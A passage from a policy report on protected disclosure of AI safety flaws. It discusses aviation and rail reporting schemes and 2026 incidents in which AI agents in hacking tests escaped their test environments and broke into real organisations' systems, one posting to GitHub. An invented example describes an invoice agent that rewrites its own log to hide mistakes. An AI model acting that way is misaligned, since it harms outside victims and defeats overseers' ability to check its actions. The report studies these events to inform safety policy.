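# Protected disclosure of AI safety flaws to neutral parties

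## What protected disclosure is, and why developers hold back

Protected disclosure is the reporting of a safety flaw, or an event it caused, under rules that limit how anyone may use the report against whoever made it. Aviation, rail and medicine have used versions of it for years. In artificial intelligence (AI), it would work roughly as follows. A company that develops AI systems, or an outside evaluator that tests them, finds something dangerous and reports it to a neutral recipient, a body with no power to punish, license or halt and no commercial stake in the outcome. A set of legal, contractual and technical rules, called the firewall, then keeps the report from enforcers, meaning the regulators, prosecutors and attorneys general who can impose a penalty or ask a court for one. The hope is that companies will then share information they would otherwise withhold. The drawback is that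 some misconduct may go unpunished and the public may hear of some dangers late or not at all.

### The disclosures of July 2026

Protected disclosure became a practical concern in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model the agents used.

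OpenAI did not at first know that its own models had breached Hugging Face, according to the technical report it published in August. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a customer asking whether the breach had touched its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity around an internal test of hacking ability, but nobody yet connected the two events. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same event, had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up and had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test for which it had deliberately weakened their safeguards.

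OpenAI released the details more slowly. On 24 July, as executives at other AI companies pressed for more, it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July it added seven bullet points, acknowledging in one that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this with the victim's much fuller account. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

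Meanwhile OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to start reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. They learned of a break-in, possibly months old, because OpenAI had published an account of a different one, which is a clear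 example of how a disclosure can benefit people other than the developer that makes it.

The events of July 2026, however, are weaker evidence that developers hide things than they may appear. OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic went public six days after finding its incidents. Most of the delay before 20 July seems to have come from failing to notice the problem. OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the same family of tests on 27 June and decided that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server. They told the vendor of the affected software the next day and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reporting channel cannot help a company that has not understood what it has found, although an outsider who had seen similar signals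 elsewhere might have understood sooner.

These accounts also come from the companies themselves, and they describe events whose victims could have found out on their own. When a flaw turns up in a test and harms nobody, there is no victim to discover it if the developer says nothing.

State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI in June, well before these events, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began it before OpenAI's disclosure, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The attack on Hugging Face made the inquiry more urgent, an FTC official told Reuters in BNN Bloomberg's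 *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, among other things. Although the disclosures did not start the inquiry, they probably helped the FTC decide what to request.

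### What a report can cost

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about a flaw in its system, and that knowledge can incriminate it. It has the test transcripts, the server logs and the model itself, while outsiders have only what the developer publishes and what they can get the system to do. Much of the developer's legal exposure depends on what it knew. According to a Reuters explainer of 16 September, carried by the broadcaster CNA, the FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known weaknesses, and the Justice Department could argue that a company "recklessly or knowingly" allowed its system to commit a crime. In either case, a written report of a flaw is dated proof that the company knew about it. If the company keeps the system running for three weeks while engineers look for a fix, the report shows that it did so knowingly.

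Fines are the most visible cost, but possibly not the largest. A California law on AI risk disclosure, one of several relevant state laws, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. It is harder to put an upper limit on what lawsuits and prosecutions could cost. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the event to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when their hacking tests end in real hacks. In October, eight state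 attorneys general, by Engadget's count, sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

Disclosure can also hurt a developer's business. Customers who read that an agent broke out of its test environment may reasonably wonder what it would do in their own systems. Rivals also learn from flaw reports. A more detailed report is more useful, but the details show how a company tests, where its safeguards fail and what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI's announcement, for example, revealed that the company had a more capable model than the one it was selling.

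Reporting a flaw can also stop work. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause in external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models. OpenAI accepted tighter controls that slowed its research, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it had described pausing another pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. These pauses followed from finding the problems, not from publishing them. But a company that has told outsiders about a flaw will find it much harder to carry on as before, and its managers know this when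 they decide whether to tell.

Staying silent is also risky, since concealment can itself be an offence and looks bad when it comes out. A company that cared only about its own exposure would compare the harm it would suffer from reporting now with the harm from later discovery, multiplied by the chance of discovery. That chance may be small for a flaw seen only in internal tests, since even actual intrusions can go unnoticed, as they did at two of the organisations that Claude broke into. US law does little to force disclosure. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing, with no leak, no investor impact and no injured consumer, may have no clear duty to tell anyone, according to CNA's explainer.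 Legislators can respond by punishing concealment more heavily or by making discovery more likely. Protected disclosure encourages reporting by reducing the harm that a company suffers when it reports.

It is uncertain how much more developers would disclose if they were protected, because companies sometimes report without protection. Anthropic publicly reported three incidents that two of the victims had not noticed. It may have helped that OpenAI had gone first and that Hugging Face's chief executive had publicly thanked OpenAI for its co-operation. The public record contains only cases that somebody disclosed or discovered, so it cannot show how many flaws developers have kept to themselves.

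### From hazard to harm

Much of the argument about what companies should report depends on how early the duty, or the protection, begins. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, a condition of the system that could contribute to harm. A situation arises when the system meets an outside environment in which the hazard matters. If an event follows, it is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did.

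In an invented example, a developer sells an AI agent that processes invoices for other companies. In testing, its engineers find that the agent sometimes alters its own action log after making a mistake, so that the person who checks the log sees nothing wrong. That tendency is a hazard. It becomes a situation when a customer starts to rely on the log to approve payments. One day the agent sends money to the wrong supplier and rewrites the log, but the bank happens to reject the transfer, which makes this a near miss. If the bank lets the next one through, the customer's loss is a harm event.

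Here, a flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or could have, so near misses count. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident more narrowly, as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy, which excludes a near miss unless it also violated a policy. Under that definition, a law requiring companies to report "incidents" might not cover the rejected bank transfer. Under either definition, it would not cover the altered logs in the test lab, even though the engineers knew about them before anyone had lost anything, when a warning to other developers would have helped most.

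### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries from nuclear power to pesticides, distinguish two purposes that such a system can have. The first is safety learning, which means finding out what went wrong, or nearly did, so that the same organisation and others can prevent a repeat. The second is accountability, which means holding someone responsible for past harm through penalties or required corrections. A single system could in theory do both, but Wei and Heim conclude that such systems are rare because the two purposes tend to require opposite designs.

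To learn from the invoice agent, other developers need a frank description of its behaviour, the training methods that may have produced it, the engineers' unproven guesses about the cause and the fixes that failed, but not the company's name. They also need the report early, before the hazard causes harm. Early reports have to be voluntary, because an outsider can hardly enforce a duty to report something that only the developer has seen. An enforcer, by contrast, needs the company's name, the dates, a record of who knew what, and a threshold clear enough to establish that the company crossed it. Once the engineers expect their guesses to reach the enforcer, they will ask a lawyer to write the report, and the lawyer will cut the guesses first. Wei and Heim give the example of a voluntary system in which companies report directly to a regulator, which would be ineffective if the prospect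 of fines deterred them from reporting.

They propose building more than one system. A voluntary channel modeled on aviation's could be used for learning, while a separate channel for citizens' complaints could inform regulatory audits. They do not dwell on the problem of who decides which channel an event belongs in. If the company decides, it has an incentive to choose the more lenient one. The evidence also comes from industries with settled technology and long-established regulators, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

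Existing channels for reporting AI flaws do not meet the need for safety learning. Public databases of AI incidents depend on volunteers, and Wei and Heim note that they often lack the information that safety learning requires. Most of the leading contributors to the best-known database come from civil society, not industry. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and databases. Only three let reporters stay anonymous, and recipients did not by default pass reports on to others who might have the same flaw. These channels mainly serve researchers and users who find flaws from outside, whereas a developer disclosing a flaw in its own system has more information to give and faces greater risk in giving it.

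### What protected disclosure is not

Discussions of AI policy often confuse protected disclosure with four other arrangements that also reveal flaws or shield people from their consequences. The example of the altered logs helps distinguish them.

Under protected disclosure, the developer of the invoice agent sends its findings to the neutral recipient. The recipient removes whatever would identify the company and warns other developers to check whether their agents do the same. An enforcer cannot use the report against the company, though the rules may still let it act on evidence it finds independently.

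Suppose instead that management decides to say nothing and one of the engineers becomes a whistleblower, taking the test results to a regulator or a journalist. Any legal protection goes to the engineer, who should not lose a job over it, and not to the company, which the engineer may want to see punished. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their analysis, and it does differ in assuming that the organisation is unwilling to talk, whereas protected disclosure assumes that it would talk if doing so were safe. The two mechanisms can support each other, because managers who suspect that an engineer will go to an outsider have more reason to report first.

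Mandatory incident reporting would take the decision to disclose away from the company. A statute would specify which events it must report, to which authority and by when, and would usually penalise silence. Such statutes tend to apply only once there is serious harm, so the developer might have to report a problem after a customer had lost money, but not while it was confined to the lab. The authority that receives the report may also be able to fine the company. A legislature could, however, combine compulsion with protection by requiring the developer to report the altered logs and forbidding the use of that report as evidence against it.

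OpenAI and Anthropic used public disclosure in July. If the invoice company did the same, it would describe the flaw on its website, and every customer could start checking payments that afternoon, which no confidential channel can match. But nothing would restrict what readers did with the information, including plaintiffs' lawyers, competitors and any fraudster who wanted to use an agent that hides what it has done.

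General immunity, finally, would free the company from liability for the altered logs whether or not it had told anybody. A customer who lost money could not recover it, even with evidence from the customer's own bank. Critics sometimes object to protected disclosure as if it were general immunity, and a badly drafted scheme could come close to that. But protected disclosure attaches protection to the act of reporting, so a company that kept quiet gets none. The customer can also still use the bank records, because they existed before the report.

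### The three parts of a scheme

A protected disclosure scheme must specify who receives the report, what anyone may use it for, and what penalty, if any, the reporter avoids. These choices are independent of each other.

The recipient might be a government body without enforcement powers, as in the aviation reporting system that the US space agency NASA runs, or a body set up by the industry, as in the proposed SAFE exchange for AI failures. It might also be the regulator itself, in which case protection depends entirely on the rules on use and the relief from penalties. The rules on use range from a use bar, which stops an enforcer from relying on the report but lets it act on evidence found independently, to a derivative-use bar, which also excludes whatever the enforcer finds by following up the report. Privilege can also keep the document out of court proceedings, including private lawsuits.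 The relief from penalties, or sanction waiver, applies to the violation rather than the document. The enforcer promises a smaller penalty, or none, for a breach that the company reported in time.

If the invoice company reports to the regulator under a sanction waiver, it may avoid a fine, but a customer may still quote the report in a lawsuit. With a use bar but no waiver, the report can't be used as evidence, but the regulator can still impose the full fine if an inspector comes across the altered logs.

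METR is now close to the remaining combination, a neutral recipient with no rule on how disclosures may be used. It has no power to fine or license anyone, and developers have let it examine material they would not publish. Anthropic's terms for a planned review, for example, include access to all the transcripts from its three incidents. METR is also among the organisations from which the FTC intends to demand information, according to the official quoted by BNN Bloomberg. If that demand covers what developers have shown METR in confidence, METR's lack of enforcement powers will not keep the material from the FTC, which can take enforcement action.

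## What makes a recipient neutral: lessons from aviation and rail

American aviation has had a neutral recipient for safety reports for fifty years. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects pilots' accounts of their own mistakes on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), without telling the FAA who the pilots are. The FAA is the regulator that could fine them or suspend their licences. The railroad regulator copied the system, but most railroads have declined to use it.

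### How NASA came to hold pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud when it hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that the United pilots reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme, and that United warned all its pilots. Nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

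The crash behind ASRS was a failure to pass information on rather than a case of fear, since nobody at United had hidden anything. Fear became an issue when the FAA tried to build the missing channel. The NTSB had recommended a reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and the FAA started its own in spring 1975. By NASA's account, the FAA soon recognised that its enforcement role would make people less willing to trust the scheme. It asked NASA to take over because NASA had no regulatory role and its researchers wanted data on human error. NASA began operating the system on 15 April 1976, while the FAA paid for it and offered incentives to report, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026).

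NASA's account supports the claim that the FAA expected distrust of its scheme, but it doesn't establish that pilots had refused to use it. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter under NASA. The account gives no figures for the months before the transfer, so nobody can say how many of those reports resulted from the change of recipient.

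### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above the altitude the controller assigned. The pilot fills in a NASA form, online or on paper, explaining what happened. The FAA will waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation only if the pilot can prove having filed the form within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it. An identification strip at the top of the form has the pilot's name and address and the date and time of receipt.

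NASA first sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, so confidentiality does not extend to them. Two analysts read every other report within five working days, sort it by subject and urgency, and combine it with any other reports of the same event, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They choose some reports for detailed analysis and keep only a broad classification of the rest.

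An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask, for example, whether the instruction was garbled or the pilot was tired. ASRS is confidential but not anonymous because NASA has to know who the reporter is for long enough to ask such questions. After the analysis, NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing and deletes its own copy of the details. The analysts also remove anything else that could identify the pilot, even indirectly. NASA then adds the coded record to a public database and destroys the original report.

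If the FAA later learns of the altitude error from radar data, it can still open a case, and the pilot can produce the strip to claim the waiver. But NASA no longer has anything that connects the pilot to the report, so it couldn't identify the pilot even under a court order. The protection is weakest before NASA returns the strip, because NASA still has both the pilot's name and the report.

When a report describes a hazard that others need to know about, the analysts send an alert to whoever can deal with it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. In 2023 they alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing pavement markings, and the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X. NASA also discusses the most serious alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. Since 1979 it has published excerpts from reports in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, so that pilots can learn from each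 other's mistakes.

A recipient with no power to punish can't force anyone to fix a problem either. ASRS, for example, can't order anyone to act on an alert. In the programme's first quarter, NASA issued 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108. Between 1999 and 2006, the annual response rate ranged from 24% to 36%, according to an older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The two sets of figures may not cover the same kinds of alert, and an organisation can fix a problem without replying.

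### What fifty years of reports can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical phases of flight, and with a part in the origins of the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. NASA runs ASRS, so these are claims about its own system, and it describes the number of accidents prevented as "unknowable". Better aircraft, training and radar also made flying safer over the same period, and there is no control group to isolate the effect of ASRS.

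The reports also can't measure how often things go wrong, because they are voluntary. NASA warns against treating them as a representative sample. The annual total fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded aircraft and not because crews had become more careful. A rise is just as hard to interpret, since it could result from more hazards, more willingness to report or an easier form. The reports can, however, establish a minimum. Pilots reported 34,404 cases of overshooting an altitude from 1988 to 1994, so the true number was probably at least that high.

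Similarly, a recipient of AI reports could not work out from voluntary disclosures how often agents alter their own logs, but reports from three developers would be enough to show that the problem is not limited to one company's training methods.

Airlines now play a larger part in ASRS than its design suggests. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, part of a 2025 application to keep collecting reports, estimates that ASRS will receive 126,000 a year, including 107,100 that airlines forward from their own reporting programmes. The neutral recipient therefore depends on companies for 85% of its reports. NASA has long seen a risk that staff will not be entirely frank in company-run programmes and that managers will be tempted to suppress findings that embarrass the company.

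ASRS reports, however, always come from individuals. NASA states that none come from business entities, and the FAA promises its waiver to the person who reports. This limits what ASRS can teach about disclosure by AI developers. A pilot who admits to an altitude error puts a licence at risk but seldom reveals anything commercially valuable about the airline, whereas a developer that reports a flaw is describing its own product. A pilot is also easier to keep anonymous. Once NASA has removed the name, date and flight number, the report could have come from any of many thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a useful account of how a model failed may be enough for an informed reader to guess which one built it.

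### The FAA's programme for companies

Airlines, repair stations and manufacturers that want protection for themselves use a different channel, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, in which they report by name to the regulator itself. The FAA will forgo a fine if the company came forward promptly, before the agency learned of the violation by other means, and the violation was inadvertent and did not show that the company was unfit to operate. The company must also stop the violation at once and agree with the FAA on a lasting fix and a schedule for it. FAA inspectors then check the work, and the agency can reopen the case if the company does not do what it promised.

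This arrangement gives up neutrality in exchange for follow-through. NASA can send an alert and hope for a reply, but the FAA knows which company has the problem and can make it prove that the problem is fixed. However, the FAA's closeness to airlines can make it too lenient. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure and let the aircraft keep flying for several more days, although Southwest had not yet inspected them all. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008 and later settled for $7.5 million.

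The rules had required Southwest to stop the violation immediately, so the failure was in how one office applied them. But that office both received the disclosure and decided whether the aircraft could fly, and nobody outside it had to approve the decision.

A more basic limitation for AI is that the programme deals with violations of existing rules, such as a missed inspection. A developer whose invoice agent rewrites its own logs may not have broken any rule, so the regulator would have no penalty to waive. The developer may also not know how to train the behaviour away, so it could hardly promise a lasting fix by a given date.

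### The railroads that stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railroads, began testing a version of ASRS called the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007 and launched it in full in 2014. As with ASRS, NASA receives the reports. A worker who has, for example, exceeded a temporary speed limit usually has three working days to report it. NASA removes the identifying details, waits at least 30 days and sends the report to a review team at the railroad. The team, made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, looks for the cause and recommends a fix.

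C3RS is in one way a closer precedent for AI than ASRS, because it can protect the company as well as the worker. According to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, if a worker's report qualifies, the railroad generally gets the same relief from FRA enforcement as the worker. The worker is also safe from discipline by the railroad.

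GAO counted only 23 participants among nearly 800 railroads in August 2022, covering about 23% of eligible workers. They included none of the seven largest freight railroads (the Class I companies), although two had taken part in the pilot phase.

GAO asked 14 railroads why they were not taking part in the scheme, though it did not choose them to represent the whole industry. Ten, including all seven Class I railroads, said they already had internal reporting systems. Six worried about losing the power to discipline staff, and three of them feared that workers would file reports just to escape punishment. Five complained that the information arrived too late to be useful, and five doubted its confidentiality. One small freight railroad pointed out that with so few employees and incidents, people would be able to guess who had reported. A Class I railroad worried that what the FRA's inspector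 heard on a review team might affect the agency's inspections. NASA's independence from the regulator mattered to workers who feared punishment, but a railroad cannot take part unless its managers agree, and they worried mainly about losing control over discipline and paying for a second system.

The railroads that did join had mixed results. Derailments fell at three of the pilot sites and injuries at one, though the sites that volunteered may have been the ones already trying hardest. Some participants told GAO that they had discovered problems management didn't know about, including speeding at a particular temporary restriction. One former participant had seen no drop in close calls. A small railroad that joined in 2019 had received only one report, and a passenger railroad's team had to work with a report that read only "I was speeding". NASA sought more details on 73% of reports but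 got them in only 60% of those cases.

The largest railroads briefly seemed to change their minds after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and released toxic gases. The following month all seven Class I railroads pledged to join C3RS, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. Norfolk Southern agreed early in 2024 to a pilot for about 1,000 workers, by the U.S. Department of Transportation's count, and BNSF followed later that year. By August 2025 none had joined fully. The railroads complained that the scheme was cumbersome and no better than their own, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. No Class I freight railroad has ever stayed in C3RS beyond a pilot, according to Kelley (2025).

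The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 entries in August 2026, including Norfolk Southern's pilot but not BNSF. GAO's count of 23 four years earlier is not quite comparable, because it includes six small railroads that had joined under one agreement. If those six count as one, participation has risen from 18 to 21, largely without the companies that employ most of the industry's workers.

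The FRA has since made it easier for railroads to join. They used to need a waiver from the rules on certifying engineers and conductors, but in April 2026 the agency wrote that exemption into its regulations. However, the agency's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) also confirms that a review team can deny protection to a worker whose report NASA has accepted. New York's transit authority had asked the FRA to leave that decision to NASA alone. The FRA replied that teams seldom overrule NASA, that union members of the team must agree, and that the power is needed in case a worker has concealed something disqualifying, such as drinking on duty. That concern is reasonable, but a worker who trusts NASA completely may still not know what will happen after filing, because managers and the regulator help decide who qualifies.

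An AI scheme could follow aviation and rail more closely by taking reports from individual engineers instead of companies. There are enough engineers to make anonymity plausible, and they often see a flaw first. But the developer would have to let them share its secrets and agree not to punish them for it. Employers readily refuse when they believe an internal system is good enough, as the railroads have shown.

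### Six tests of neutrality

These histories suggest six tests for a recipient, which are harder to apply than they look. The recipient should have no power to punish and no commercial stake. It should store what it receives securely, have independent funding and technical competence, and be trusted by both sides.

The FAA gave up its own reporting scheme because the agency could punish the people it wanted to hear from. The concern about inspectors on railroad review teams shows that it also matters who else sees the reports. A recipient without enforcement powers will not reassure potential reporters if its staff share identifiable reports with colleagues who have those powers.

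A recipient with no commercial stake can still have an interest in the reports. NASA wanted the data for its research, so it had a reason to run the aviation reporting system well, but it gained nothing if one airline looked worse than another. A company that sells AI models, or sells testing to companies that do, might gain or lose a lot from a rival's or customer's report.

Custody of reports is the aviation model's greatest strength for individuals but its greatest weakness for companies. NASA can refuse freedom-of-information requests for a reporter's identity partly on grounds of personal privacy, which a corporation could not claim. A developer would need the exemption for confidential business information or a new law. A pilot's account of a missed altitude is also harmless in anyone's hands, whereas an AI flaw report might include a working method for defeating a model's safeguards,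 so a leak could hurt the public as well as the developer. Destroying the original after analysis would limit that risk, but investigators might then be unable to revisit a flaw that proved more important than expected.

ASRS would fail a strict test of independent funding, because the FAA pays for it. The FRA likewise reimburses NASA for C3RS. Pilots seem to accept this, presumably because paying for ASRS does not let the FAA see their names. But whoever pays controls how much the recipient can do, and NASA told GAO that the number of follow-up calls it can make to railroad workers depends on funding. Each programme costs about $3 million a year, which is roughly $24 per expected report for ASRS and $750 for C3RS, which expects only 4,000 reports. An agency looking for savings would therefore find C3RS easy to cut. An AI recipient might also start out with high fixed costs and few reports.

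In aviation, the analysts who handle safety reports have been pilots, controllers or mechanics, so they know what to ask when they phone the person who filed one. AI analysts would have to read long agent transcripts, judge whether a fault came from the model or the software around it, and decide which other developers to warn. A form that takes half an hour to fill in would rarely give them enough information to do this.

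Both the people who report and the enforcer have to trust the system, and the enforcer must be willing to give up penalties to encourage reports it may never see in full. NASA included representatives of the aviation industry and its unions on an advisory committee from the beginning, and attributes much of the system's acceptance to them. When NASA invited public comment in 2025, it received 640 responses, which were overwhelmingly supportive, and several cited NASA's lack of enforcement powers. People who comment on such notices are probably already users, however. C3RS also had the unions' general support, but it stalled because it lacked management's support.

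### Candidates for AI

Among US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looks most like NASA. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency that does not regulate, so it has no regulatory power to punish those who report flaws. It has also tested unreleased models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests it is competent to assess reports. It is less able to keep them confidential, because an agreement between CAISI and a developer cannot stop a court or the FTC from demanding a document. CAISI also sits within the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls and promotes American business. When the department renamed the centre in 2025, removing "safety" from its title, it also assigned the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. Developers may find that reassuring, but a consumer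 group or a state attorney general might doubt the centre's neutrality.

The UK AI Security Institute also has no power to fine or license developers, and it tests their models by agreement. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could change its duties without consulting Parliament. In 2025 the government replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name and announced a team on criminal misuse that would work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. This makes sense for research on crime, but it brings people who might read a developer's confidential report closer to law enforcement. Since most leading developers are American, US enforcers could also demand the developer's own copy of the report.

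A legislature could instead create a public body that meets most of the tests. It could deny the body enforcement powers, forbid it to share identifiable reports, guarantee its budget for several years and bar its staff from holding shares in AI companies. But legislation could not make the body competent or trusted. The FAA could hand its scheme to NASA within a year because NASA already had a research staff and a reputation. A new body would have to compete for staff with developers that pay far more, and persuade companies to report to it before it had shown that it could keep reports confidential.

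A university or non-profit could start sooner because it would not need a new law. It can also refuse money from developers, although that may leave it dependent on a few donors with their own views about AI. The main difficulty is protecting the records it holds, as the FTC's planned demand to METR suggests. Boston College had promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews sealed until they died. In 2011 US prosecutors subpoenaed the recordings on behalf of British police, and courts ordered the college to hand over some of them. A private institution cannot reliably promise confidentiality without legal protection. An exchange run by the developers themselves, like the proposed SAFE, would have the same problem and a commercial stake.

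None of these candidates passes all six tests, but the work can be divided between bodies. In C3RS, NASA keeps the names while a separate team studies the de-identified reports. A small statutory body could likewise take in developers' reports and question their engineers, then pass technical descriptions to specialists at CAISI or the UK institute. This is probably the most promising arrangement, because it uses existing expertise without asking those agencies to protect identities. But there are so few developers that a description detailed enough to be useful to the specialists would often reveal the company.

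### The risk of capture

A recipient that industry trusts may come to share industry's view of safety. Economists call this capture when it happens to a regulator, and the Southwest case is an example of what critics fear. A voluntary scheme adds pressure because companies can leave or refuse to join. After their 2023 pledge, the Class I railroads sought changes to C3RS that they considered necessary, according to Railway Age's *BNSF*. The working group negotiating their participation ended in 2025 without an agreement. An AI recipient would be more exposed to this pressure. If one of five leading developers threatened to stop reporting, the recipient could lose perhaps a fifth of its information, and its staff might soften an alert to prevent that.

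Capture does less damage, however, when the recipient cannot offer leniency. Southwest's aircraft kept flying because an FAA supervisor with authority over the airline allowed it. An analyst at NASA could not have excused the missed inspections or cleared the aircraft to fly. A captured recipient without such powers could still delay a warning, remove so much detail that nobody could act on it, or wrongly reassure the public.

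Openness makes those failures easier to detect. Anyone can search the de-identified ASRS database, and people have done so more than 420,000 times since 2006. NASA has also run searches for journalists, including one for CBS News on hazardous materials. A recipient of AI safety reports could publish them in de-identified form in the same way, along with the number of alerts it sent, how long each took and how many developers replied. It could put independent researchers and consumer representatives on its advisory committee alongside developers, and make its analysts wait before taking jobs with the companies whose reports they had handled.

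The danger also depends on how much other oversight there is. ASRS has never had to keep aviation safe by itself, because the FAA also inspects airlines and the NTSB investigates crashes. No federal agency routinely inspects AI developers the way the FAA inspects airlines, so fewer people would be in a position to notice if a recipient of the developers' reports became too close to them.

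## How a firewall keeps a report out of enforcement

NASA can keep a pilot's name from the FAA because it no longer has the name. A body that takes reports from AI developers would probably have to keep them longer, and it could not refuse a subpoena just because it has no power to punish. It would need legal limits on how others can use the reports.

A scheme can use one or more of six kinds of rule. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are confidentiality of the reporter's identity, exemption from public-records requests, a use bar, a derivative-use bar, privilege and a sanction waiver. The order is only rough because the rules restrain different people. A sanction waiver may give more protection against a regulator than all the others, but it gives none against a customer who sues.

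### Keeping back the name and the file

Under identity confidentiality, the recipient of a report and its staff can pass on what the report describes but not who sent it. In aviation, the enforcer, the FAA, also promises not to seek identifying information. Under its advisory circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA will not release anything that might reveal who was involved in a reported event, and the FAA will not ask for it. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. These promises do not cover reports of accidents and crimes, which the FAA receives with names included.

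Congress has made similar promises to companies. The U.S. Code's *Furnishing of information, data, or reports by Federal agencies* bars staff of the Bureau of Transportation Statistics from disclosing data that would identify the person or organisation that supplied it, and from using the data for anything except statistics. The bureau also collects near-miss reports from offshore oil and gas companies under a related confidentiality law. This programme is a closer precedent for AI than the pilots' system because the firms report on their own operations.

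An exemption from public-records requests restrains the government body that holds a developer's report. Without one, a journalist, a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent, and the agency would have to argue that some general exception applied. A specific exemption removes the need for that argument. It does not stop a court from ordering the agency to produce the report or another agency from asking for it. It also gives the agency no grounds to refuse Congress, whose committees can publish what they receive. A private recipient such as METR doesn't need the exemption, because these laws generally apply only to public bodies.

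### Barring enforcers from using a report

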